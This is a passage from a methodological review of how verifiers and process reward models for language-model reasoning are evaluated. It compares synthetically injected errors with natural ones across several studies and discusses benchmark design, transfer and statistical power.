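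Their method, Veracity Search, looks for the set of true-or-false labels that best fits the known correct answer. For a problem x, a chain z and a correct answer y*, it scores a list of labels v by

R(v) = P(v, y* | x, z),

which is the probability that a language model gives to the labels and the answer together. The idea is that correct labels should make the correct answer more likely. The search starts from a reasonable first guess, then repeatedly picks a statement at random and flips its label. It keeps the flip if the score rises, and sometimes keeps it if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck. The main tests use 200 such attempts per chain.

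Kim and colleagues inject errors by negating each statement in a correct chain with probability 0.5. In one example, this negates six of eleven statements. The search labels nine of the eleven correctly, a similarity of 0.82. It fails to flag "Max is wooden" as an error, even though the correct answer is that Max is not wooden.

Qwen3-4B writes the chains for the natural errors. The table compares average similarity for Veracity Search and for prompting a model to label all the statements at once. The scores for injected errors use Qwen3-4B as the verifier.

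| Problems | Verifier | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Single prompt | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| PrOntoQA | Veracity Search | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| CommonsenseQA | Single prompt | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| CommonsenseQA | Veracity Search | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Veracity Search keeps a clear lead in both conditions. It is uncertain whether its score falls on CommonsenseQA, because Kim and colleagues report 0.935 in one place and 0.860 in another for what appears to be the same test with injected errors.

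### What changes besides the origin of the errors

The two columns also differ in how common errors are. About half the statements in the injected chains are false, so marking every statement true would score about 0.50. On the natural chains, it would score the share of statements that are true, which Kim and colleagues do not report. That share may be high, since Qwen3-4B reached the right answer on 71% of PrOntoQA problems in a related test. The higher similarity on natural PrOntoQA chains is therefore weak evidence that natural errors are easier to find.

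On natural errors, Veracity Search labelled every statement correctly in 50% of the PrOntoQA chains and 59% of the CommonsenseQA chains, while the single prompt scored 0.00 on this measure for both datasets. With that prompt, the model must therefore have rejected at least one statement in almost every error-free chain. The demonstrations in the prompt may be partly to blame, because the published examples of its format label several plainly correct statements as false. If the demonstrations had the same fault, the baseline was unfairly weak.

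The labels for injected errors also come from the program's own negations, while GPT-4.1 labeled the natural errors, even on PrOntoQA, so some apparent mistakes by the verifier may be mistakes by GPT-4.1. The CommonsenseQA labels are less certain in both conditions, because GPT-4.1 also wrote the original chains for the injected test, and Kim and colleagues assumed those chains were correct.

A verifier could reject some of the negated statements for their wording alone. Some read "not Brimpuses are grimpuses", and some in CommonsenseQA begin with "Not true:" or "False:". The program also leaves the other statements unchanged, so none of them builds on a negated one, whereas a natural error can affect what the model writes next.

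Kim and colleagues could choose where the errors fell only by injecting them. With Qwen3-8B, the search had a similarity of 0.98 when they negated the first half of each chain and 0.95 when they negated the second half. To make the same comparison with natural errors, they would have had to sort the chains by where Qwen went wrong.

The difference between the conditions was clearest when Kim and colleagues used the labels to repair chains. They trained a second verifier on labels from the search, so that it no longer needed the correct answer, and negated every statement it rejected. This raised Qwen3-4B's final-answer accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points on chains with injected errors, but only from 71.2% to 73.0% on PrOntoQA chains that the model wrote itself. An injected error is a negated statement, so negating it again restores the original, but a natural error may need a different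 repair. The model also had less room to improve on its own chains, because it already answered most of those problems correctly.

### Where labelling by program breaks down

A parser works only when the model uses the expected wording. Saparov and He mark any step they cannot parse as incorrect, so a sound deduction in unfamiliar wording is labelled an error. This risk was small with models that copied the style of eight examples, but it is larger with models whose output includes explanations, hesitation and changes of approach. The steps in the GSM8K chains were in ordinary prose, so Zhao and colleagues could not label them by program and relied on the larger Llama model alone.

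Strong models also make few mistakes on easy generated problems, but the generator can make the problems harder. Llama's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 94.8% with three operators to 52.8% with ten. However, longer expressions usually need longer chains, which again makes it hard to separate the effect of chain length from that of problem difficulty. Tyen and colleagues instead chose tasks on which PaLM 2 did badly. For the four tasks that people labelled, they took 85% of the chains from those with wrong answers. This provides plenty of errors, but their frequency no longer reflects the model's ordinary output.

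The errors that models make on artificial problems also cover only some of the kinds possible in multi-step reasoning. Tyen and colleagues describe their tasks as artificial and unrealistic for real-world use, a limitation they accepted to keep the labels unambiguous. A model completing a bracket sequence can drop a symbol or lose track of its position, but the task requires no factual recall and little strategy, so it gives little opportunity for errors of those kinds.

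## Whether results carry over to real model outputs

The verifier ARES discards doubtful steps, while Entail-Prev keeps them as premises. On ClaimTrees with GPT-4o-mini, ARES beat Entail-Prev by 41 points of macro-F1. On DeltaBench, whose errors are natural, ARES scored 0.708 and Entail-Prev scored 0.699.

### The same verifiers on other data

You et al. ran their verifiers on DeltaBench and PRMBench as well as on their own datasets. Only the errors in DeltaBench are natural, since GPT-4o wrote those in PRMBench. The table gives macro-F1 for four of the eight verifiers.

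| Verifier | PRMBench, GPT-4o-mini | PRMBench, Qwen3-4B | DeltaBench, GPT-4o-mini | DeltaBench, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 0.640 | 0.636 | 0.708 | 0.498 |
| Entail-Prev | 0.596 | 0.641 | 0.699 | 0.506 |
| Entail-Base | 0.484 | 0.530 | 0.594 | 0.579 |
| Whole-chain judge | 0.643 | 0.675 | 0.381 | 0.494 |

With Qwen3-4B, ARES led Entail-Prev by 24 points on ClaimTrees but was slightly behind it on both of these datasets. You et al. write that ARES has the best macro-F1 on both with GPT-4o-mini, but the judge is ahead by 0.003 on PRMBench. That difference is far smaller than the standard deviations, so the two are effectively tied.

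The judge did very badly on DeltaBench with GPT-4o-mini, scoring 0.381. Another verifier scored 0.416 by giving every step the same label. You et al. attribute the judge's low score to the length of the reasoning chains.

Averaging over datasets hides these differences. The paper's headline result is that ARES averages 72.1% macro-F1 on four datasets, a lead of 8.2 points. Comparing ARES with the best other verifier on each dataset roughly reproduces that lead from the published scores. About 85% of the lead comes from ClaimTrees and most of the rest from the recipes.

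A rank correlation measures how closely two datasets agree on the order of the verifiers. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The values below are calculated from the published scores of all eight verifiers.

| Datasets compared | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees and DeltaBench | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| ClaimTrees and PRMBench | 0.36 | 0.45 |
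| DeltaBench and PRMBench | −0.05 | −0.17 |

With only eight verifiers, chance alone often produces correlations of this size, so the scores are not good evidence that a verifier's rank on ClaimTrees predicts its rank elsewhere. But rankings on DeltaBench and PRMBench do not predict each other either, so the origin of the errors cannot be the only factor. The benchmarks also differ in subject, step length and labelling rules.

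Settings chosen on synthetic chains may not carry over either. Cutting the number of samples to about a fifteenth barely affected ARES on ClaimTrees and the recipes, but lowered its score on PRMBench from 0.640 to 0.595. The prompts also had to change, because DeltaBench worked better with simple, natural ones, while the other datasets needed a more detailed explanation of what counts as entailment.

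Running ARES on top of the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B improved its score on ClaimTrees, but not on PRMBench, which resembles the model's mathematical training data. The reward model alone scored 0.749 on PRMBench, while ARES and Entail-Prev both scored 0.736.

### Why the lead disappears

You et al. give two explanations for the near-tie on natural data: propagated errors are limited there, and they are not always annotated. The scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

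Suppose a dataset contains 100 propagated errors, and ARES rejects them all while Entail-Prev accepts them all. If all 100 are labeled "unsound", ARES gets 100 more steps right than Entail-Prev. If half are labeled "sound", each verifier gets 50 right and they tie. They would also tie if the dataset had no propagated errors, so a tie does not show whether a dataset has many of them or none.

A third possibility is that the entailment model judges single steps poorly in ordinary text. ARES would then keep some unsound premises and drop some sound ones, which could cancel out its advantage.

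Another experiment gives tentative evidence about PRMBench. You et al. paired each correct solution with its corrupted version and checked which one a verifier scored higher. Judging by the standard errors, they used about 100 pairs. When they averaged the scores of all steps, Entail-Prev picked the correct solution in 79% of pairs and ARES in 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they used only the last step's score, ARES picked the correct solution in 66% of pairs and Entail-Prev in 24%.

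This suggests that some errors in PRMBench affect the end of the solution, even though few late steps are labeled "wrong". However, every verifier except ARES scored between 6% and 31% on the last step, below the 50% expected from guessing. The likely reason is ties, since a verifier that gives both last steps the same score has not picked the correct solution. ARES averages over many samples, so it produces fewer ties, which may account for part of its lead.

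A small annotation study could distinguish between the explanations. Only the steps on which ARES and Entail-Prev disagree can affect the gap between them. Annotators could sample those steps and judge, without seeing the existing labels, whether each one relies on an earlier error. If many do but are labeled "sound", the labels are hiding the benefit of ARES. If few do, either propagation is rare or ARES is rejecting steps for the wrong reason. You et al. inspected some of the data but do not report these counts.

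### Training on synthetic errors

Another test is to train a PRM on injected errors and see whether it finds natural ones. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang trained Llama 3.1 8B on their corrupted logic chains and tested it on ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark with natural errors. Its average F1 rose from 4.1 without this training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000.

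Chi and Wang describe the improvement as consistent, although the score on OlympiadBench fell from 5.3 to 4.1 with 5,000 examples before rising to 18.6. They also call the signal "weak but nontrivial". A simple calculation supports "weak". Suppose every solution has eight steps, and a verifier accepts a quarter of the solutions at random and names a random step in the others. It would accept 25% of the correct solutions and locate 9.4% of the first errors, for an F1 of about 14.

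An F1 as low as 4.1 can also mean that a model accepts almost everything or almost nothing. Some of the gain may come from a better balance between accepting and rejecting rather than from finding errors more accurately. Chi and Wang report only the combined score, so we can't check this.

PRMs trained on natural errors do much better. Pisano and Navigli trained a model from the same Llama family on PRM800K, which makes theirs the closest comparison. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) started from a larger Qwen model in *ScalePRM*.

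| Starting model | Added training data | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20,000 synthetic logic examples | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | PRM800K | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | PRM800K and planning data | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | models' own solutions, labelled by a model | 67.5 |

For comparison, GPT-4o scored 61.9 as a prompted judge, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 73.5.

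Rahman and colleagues' result is useful because their labels were imperfect. One Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, another checked every solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label of each step. When Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps themselves, their labels matched the vote on 89%. Imperfect labels on natural errors in the right subject thus produced a far better verifier than exact labels on injected errors in another subject. The stronger starting model explains some of the difference, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the errors.

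Chi and Wang found better transfer when they stayed within logic. They used the trained PRM for best-of-8 selection and measured how often the chosen solution had the right answer. Averaged over seven logic benchmarks, training raised this share from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen. The models generated the solutions themselves, so the errors were natural. But PRMs trained on other process data reached 57.5% and 61.0%, so most of the gain did not depend on this kind of data. The test also rewards choosing a right answer, which a PRM can do without locating an error.

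### Adding synthetic data to real data

Pisano and Navigli used their planning data as a supplement and report an average improvement of 13.4% on ProcessBench. This figure averages the relative gains of four models, and most of it comes from a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, a set of automatically labelled mathematics solutions. That model improved from 30.4 to 44.0, a relative gain of 45%. The two PRMs trained on PRM800K gained 2.4 and 2.3 points, and the already strong Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gained 0.1.

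The gains came mainly from the easier problems. For the Llama model trained on PRM800K, the planning data raised the score on grade-school problems from 61.1 to 71.4 but lowered it by about two points on each of the two olympiad-level sets.

The planning data helped more outside mathematics. On MR-Ben, a benchmark of natural reasoning in several subjects, the same Llama model improved from 25.9 to 35.7 on the non-mathematical subjects. Pisano and Navigli suggest that judging whether an action's preconditions hold teaches a PRM to look for invalid assumptions. They examined 100 cases and found that the supplemented PRMs were better at catching both badly formulated problems and calculation errors. The supplemented training sets were also larger, so a fair control would add the same amount of non-planning data.

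Transfer in the other direction was poor. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 73.5 on ProcessBench but only 30.7 on the planning chains. Further training on planning data raised its planning score to 91.2 and left its ProcessBench score almost unchanged at 73.6. A low score on synthetic chains can therefore mean that a verifier has never seen the format, and is a poor measure of how well it checks mathematics.

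### Injected errors that match natural ones

An obvious response to poor transfer is to make the injected errors more realistic. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) did this unusually thoroughly in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They wanted small models to notice and correct their own mistakes while writing a solution. Self-correction differs from judging a finished chain, but it starts with recognising an error.

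Wu and colleagues first trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on correct solutions to two tasks, multiplying two four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, and studied the mistakes that such models made. They then trained a second version of each model on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four injected errors. For example, one correct multiplication step adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252. The injected version carries a digit wrongly and gets 106,252, followed by a line marking the mistake and then a line with the correct sum. They trained the model to recognise and correct the wrong line, but not to produce it.

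To test whether the injected errors were realistic, Wu and colleagues took 100 faulty multiplication chains from each model trained on correct solutions. They generated 10,000 injected errors for the step where each chain first went wrong. For 95% to 99% of the chains, depending on the model, at least one injected error was identical to the model's own error.

For the main test, they cut each chain off right after its first error and let the second version of the model continue. The table gives the percentage of errors that this version recognised in the next line it wrote.

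| Model and task | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The models often recognised an error without correcting it. On multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of the injected errors but only 40% of the natural ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step in a quarter of cases. The training raised final-answer accuracy on multiplication by less than five percentage points. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about ten points for two models and not at all for the third.

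Wu and colleagues first suspected that checking a multiplication is as hard as doing it. They added Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, but recognition of natural errors was still poor. They concluded that a model's errors depend on the context in a way that injected errors do not.

Wu and colleagues checked realism by comparing the text of the wrong steps, but the injected errors fell at random places in the chain. A model makes its own errors where the calculation is difficult for it. If it adds two numbers wrongly and then adds them again to check, it may well make the same mistake. An injected error usually falls where the model can do the sum, so the wrong result is easier to detect. The repeated wrong steps are consistent with this explanation, though Wu and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

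This matters most when the verifier is the model that wrote the chain, or a closely related model with the same weaknesses. A different model might catch the same errors easily. The experiment did not test separate verifiers, and it used very small models. The natural errors came from the version trained only on correct solutions, not from the version being tested. Wu and colleagues checked whether injected errors matched natural ones only for multiplication, but the largest drop was on Sudoku, where the injected errors may have been less realistic.

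They also asked language models to write more realistic errors, but the generated text often included a statement that a step was wrong, or the errors were implausible. Careful prompting might fix this, but these problems show why people need to check datasets with model-written errors, such as PRMBench.

### What real chains add

Realistic wrong steps are only part of the problem, because real chains also differ in structure from the synthetic ones.

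Real chains can contain **several errors** whose effects combine, which never happens in ClaimTrees. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 structured explanations in which six language models judged whether a piece of code had a security flaw, then asked three other models to list every error in the reasoning. GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large each listed about 3.4 errors per explanation, and DeepSeek-V3 listed about seven. The exact number is uncertain because these counts differ by a factor of two and no person confirmed the lists, but all three models typically found more than one error.

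ClaimTrees states every rule, so a step either has support or does not, and a verifier never has to judge an unstated premise. Hu and colleagues had two security experts read free-form explanations by four models, covering 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Between 19% and 34% of each model's responses relied on claims that nobody could check from the code supplied. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, called a function safe because of an "accepted kernel convention". Such a claim may be true, and an expert might accept it without comment, but a verifier has to decide whether it is reasonable background knowledge or an invented premise.

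**Backtracking.** A model may write "12 × 6 = 76", then "wait, that should be 72", and continue correctly from 72. The first statement is unsound, but nothing later relies on it. The word "wait" is not a claim, so it makes little sense to ask whether the premises support it. Such re-examination is common in DeltaBench but absent from ClaimTrees and the recipes. The training chains of Wu and colleagues include it, but always in the same form, with the correction immediately after the error.

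**Steps that are hard to separate.** ARES requires a chain already divided into claims, and it judges each claim as a whole. The labelled sections in DeltaBench average about 276 tokens, enough for a dozen short calculations. If one calculation is wrong, ARES has to keep or discard the whole section. Discarding it also removes the correct results that later sections need, while keeping it leaves the error among the premises.

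A generator could add these features one at a time by deleting two rules whose consequences meet, leaving out premises that every reader would supply, inserting a withdrawn statement, or merging neighbouring steps. Running the same verifiers on each version would show which feature causes scores to fall.

### Mutation testing

Software engineers have faced the same question for decades. In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and checks whether the program's tests fail. Each altered program is called a mutant. Engineers who use this method assume that tests that catch many mutants will also catch many real faults.

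*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali et al., 2014) examined this assumption with 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code the tests ran. For 73% of the real faults, tests that caught the fault also caught more of the common kinds of mutant, but 17% had no connection to any mutant.

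Papadakis, Shin and colleagues challenged the strength of this link in 2018. Larger test suites catch more mutants and more real faults, so the two can rise together just because the suites are larger. When they compared suites of the same size, they found only a weak correlation. But the suites that caught the most mutants still found significantly more real faults than randomly chosen suites of that size. Mutants were therefore useful for improving tests but poor at predicting how many real faults the tests would find.

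Verifiers have similar confounders. For example, a model that is better at mathematics will probably find more injected errors and more natural ones, regardless of how good the verification method is. Comparing methods that use the same underlying model, as You and colleagues did, removes this confounder.

OpenAI used both inserted and natural errors in its 2024 work on CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them, so the researchers could check each critique against a known answer. On code with natural errors, people preferred critiques written by models to those written by human reviewers in 63% of cases. This is evidence that training with inserted bugs can produce a critic that is useful on natural ones. However, preference is a looser measure than the share of bugs found, and the models are now old.

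### Checking the error types first

Hu and colleagues applied mutation testing to reasoning. Their system, the Vulnerability Explanation Reasoning Auditor (VERA), makes a model record its reasoning in fixed fields: the relevant variables, what happens to each on every path through the code, and the verdict. Eight checks then look for eight types of error. Most of the checks are ordinary programs, and the rest use a language model. The fixed fields also let a program inject errors into the record, for instance by deleting a step or reversing the verdict.

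Before injecting anything, Hu and colleagues used the 3,000 explanations to test whether their error types occur in practice. The three judge models received no list of types and described errors in their own words, producing 324 labels for 41,365 errors. Hu and colleagues could assign 313 of the labels to one of their eight types. The remaining 11 covered only 21 errors, mostly formatting mistakes or peculiarities of a single function.

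This is a better basis for injection than guessing what errors look like, and makers of other datasets could copy it. But three language models supplied the labels, so any kind of error that all three overlook would be missing from them. The eight error types are also broad, which makes it easier to fit a label into one of them.

Even when injected errors cover every type, they may not resemble the natural errors within each type. One type is an invented or badly specified path through the code. About 91% of the natural errors of this type were vague conditions for taking a path. As Hu and colleagues describe it, VERA's check for this type looks for references to paths that the record never declared. The check caught every injected error aimed at it, but that is little evidence that it would catch vague conditions. Wu and colleagues' injected errors matched natural ones much more closely,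 down to the exact wrong number, but even that did not guarantee that results would carry over.

Some error types were also harder to detect than others. The check for unsupported assumptions uses a language model. With GPT-4.1, it caught only 20% to 47% of the injected assumptions, depending on the kind of security flaw, while with Mistral Large it caught at least 90%. Some verifiers therefore miss many unsupported assumptions even when the errors are artificial.

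On natural explanations, VERA flagged contradictions between the reasoning and the verdict in 64% of cases with a correct verdict and 59% of those with an incorrect one. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. Many of the flags may instead be false alarms or concern flaws that do not affect the verdict. To decide between these possibilities, researchers would need human labels for a sample of the natural explanations. The same labels would show whether the checks that did best on injected errors also do best on natural ones.

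### How many independent cases a test has

A comparison of this kind needs enough separate problems, and repeated runs on a few problems are not a substitute. For example, in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, a study of automated code review, Kwon (2026) planted one defect in each of eight pieces of code and ran four review systems on each piece three times, giving 24 results per system.

One system found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. A standard test that treats the runs as independent gives a p-value of 0.017, so if the systems were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 1.7% of the time. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so Kwon could have published the difference as significant.

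But the three runs on the same code were not independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of system and code, the system found the defect in all three runs or in none. Treating each piece of code as a single case raised the p-value to 0.0625. For a second comparison, 18 of 24 against 9 of 24, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.109. Kwon therefore withdrew the claim that any of the systems differed, but noted that the study was too small to show they were equal.

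More runs would not have helped. In the first comparison, one system did better on five pieces of code, and the two tied on the other three. If the systems were equally good, the chance that all five differences would favour the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the 0.05 significance threshold. Six differences in the same direction would give 0.031. Kwon estimates that a reliable study would need 12 to 25 pieces of code.

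Synthetic datasets make it easy to treat related problems as independent. The nine versions of the D8 chain share the same text, and all the problems in CaptainCookRecipes come from 24 recipes. A significance test should therefore treat the recipe as the unit. Cross-validation should too, so that versions of the same recipe don't appear both in the data used to choose a threshold and in the data used to test it.

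A direct test of the link between injected and natural errors could use problems for which a model has written both correct and incorrect solutions. Annotators would label the natural errors, and a generator would inject an error of the same type at a similar point in a correct solution to the same problem. Each verifier would then be scored on one natural and one injected error per problem. With 100 problems and a detection rate of about 70%, each rate would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Four hundred problems would halve that margin but would still be too few to settle a difference as small as the one between ARES and Entail-Prev on DeltaBench.
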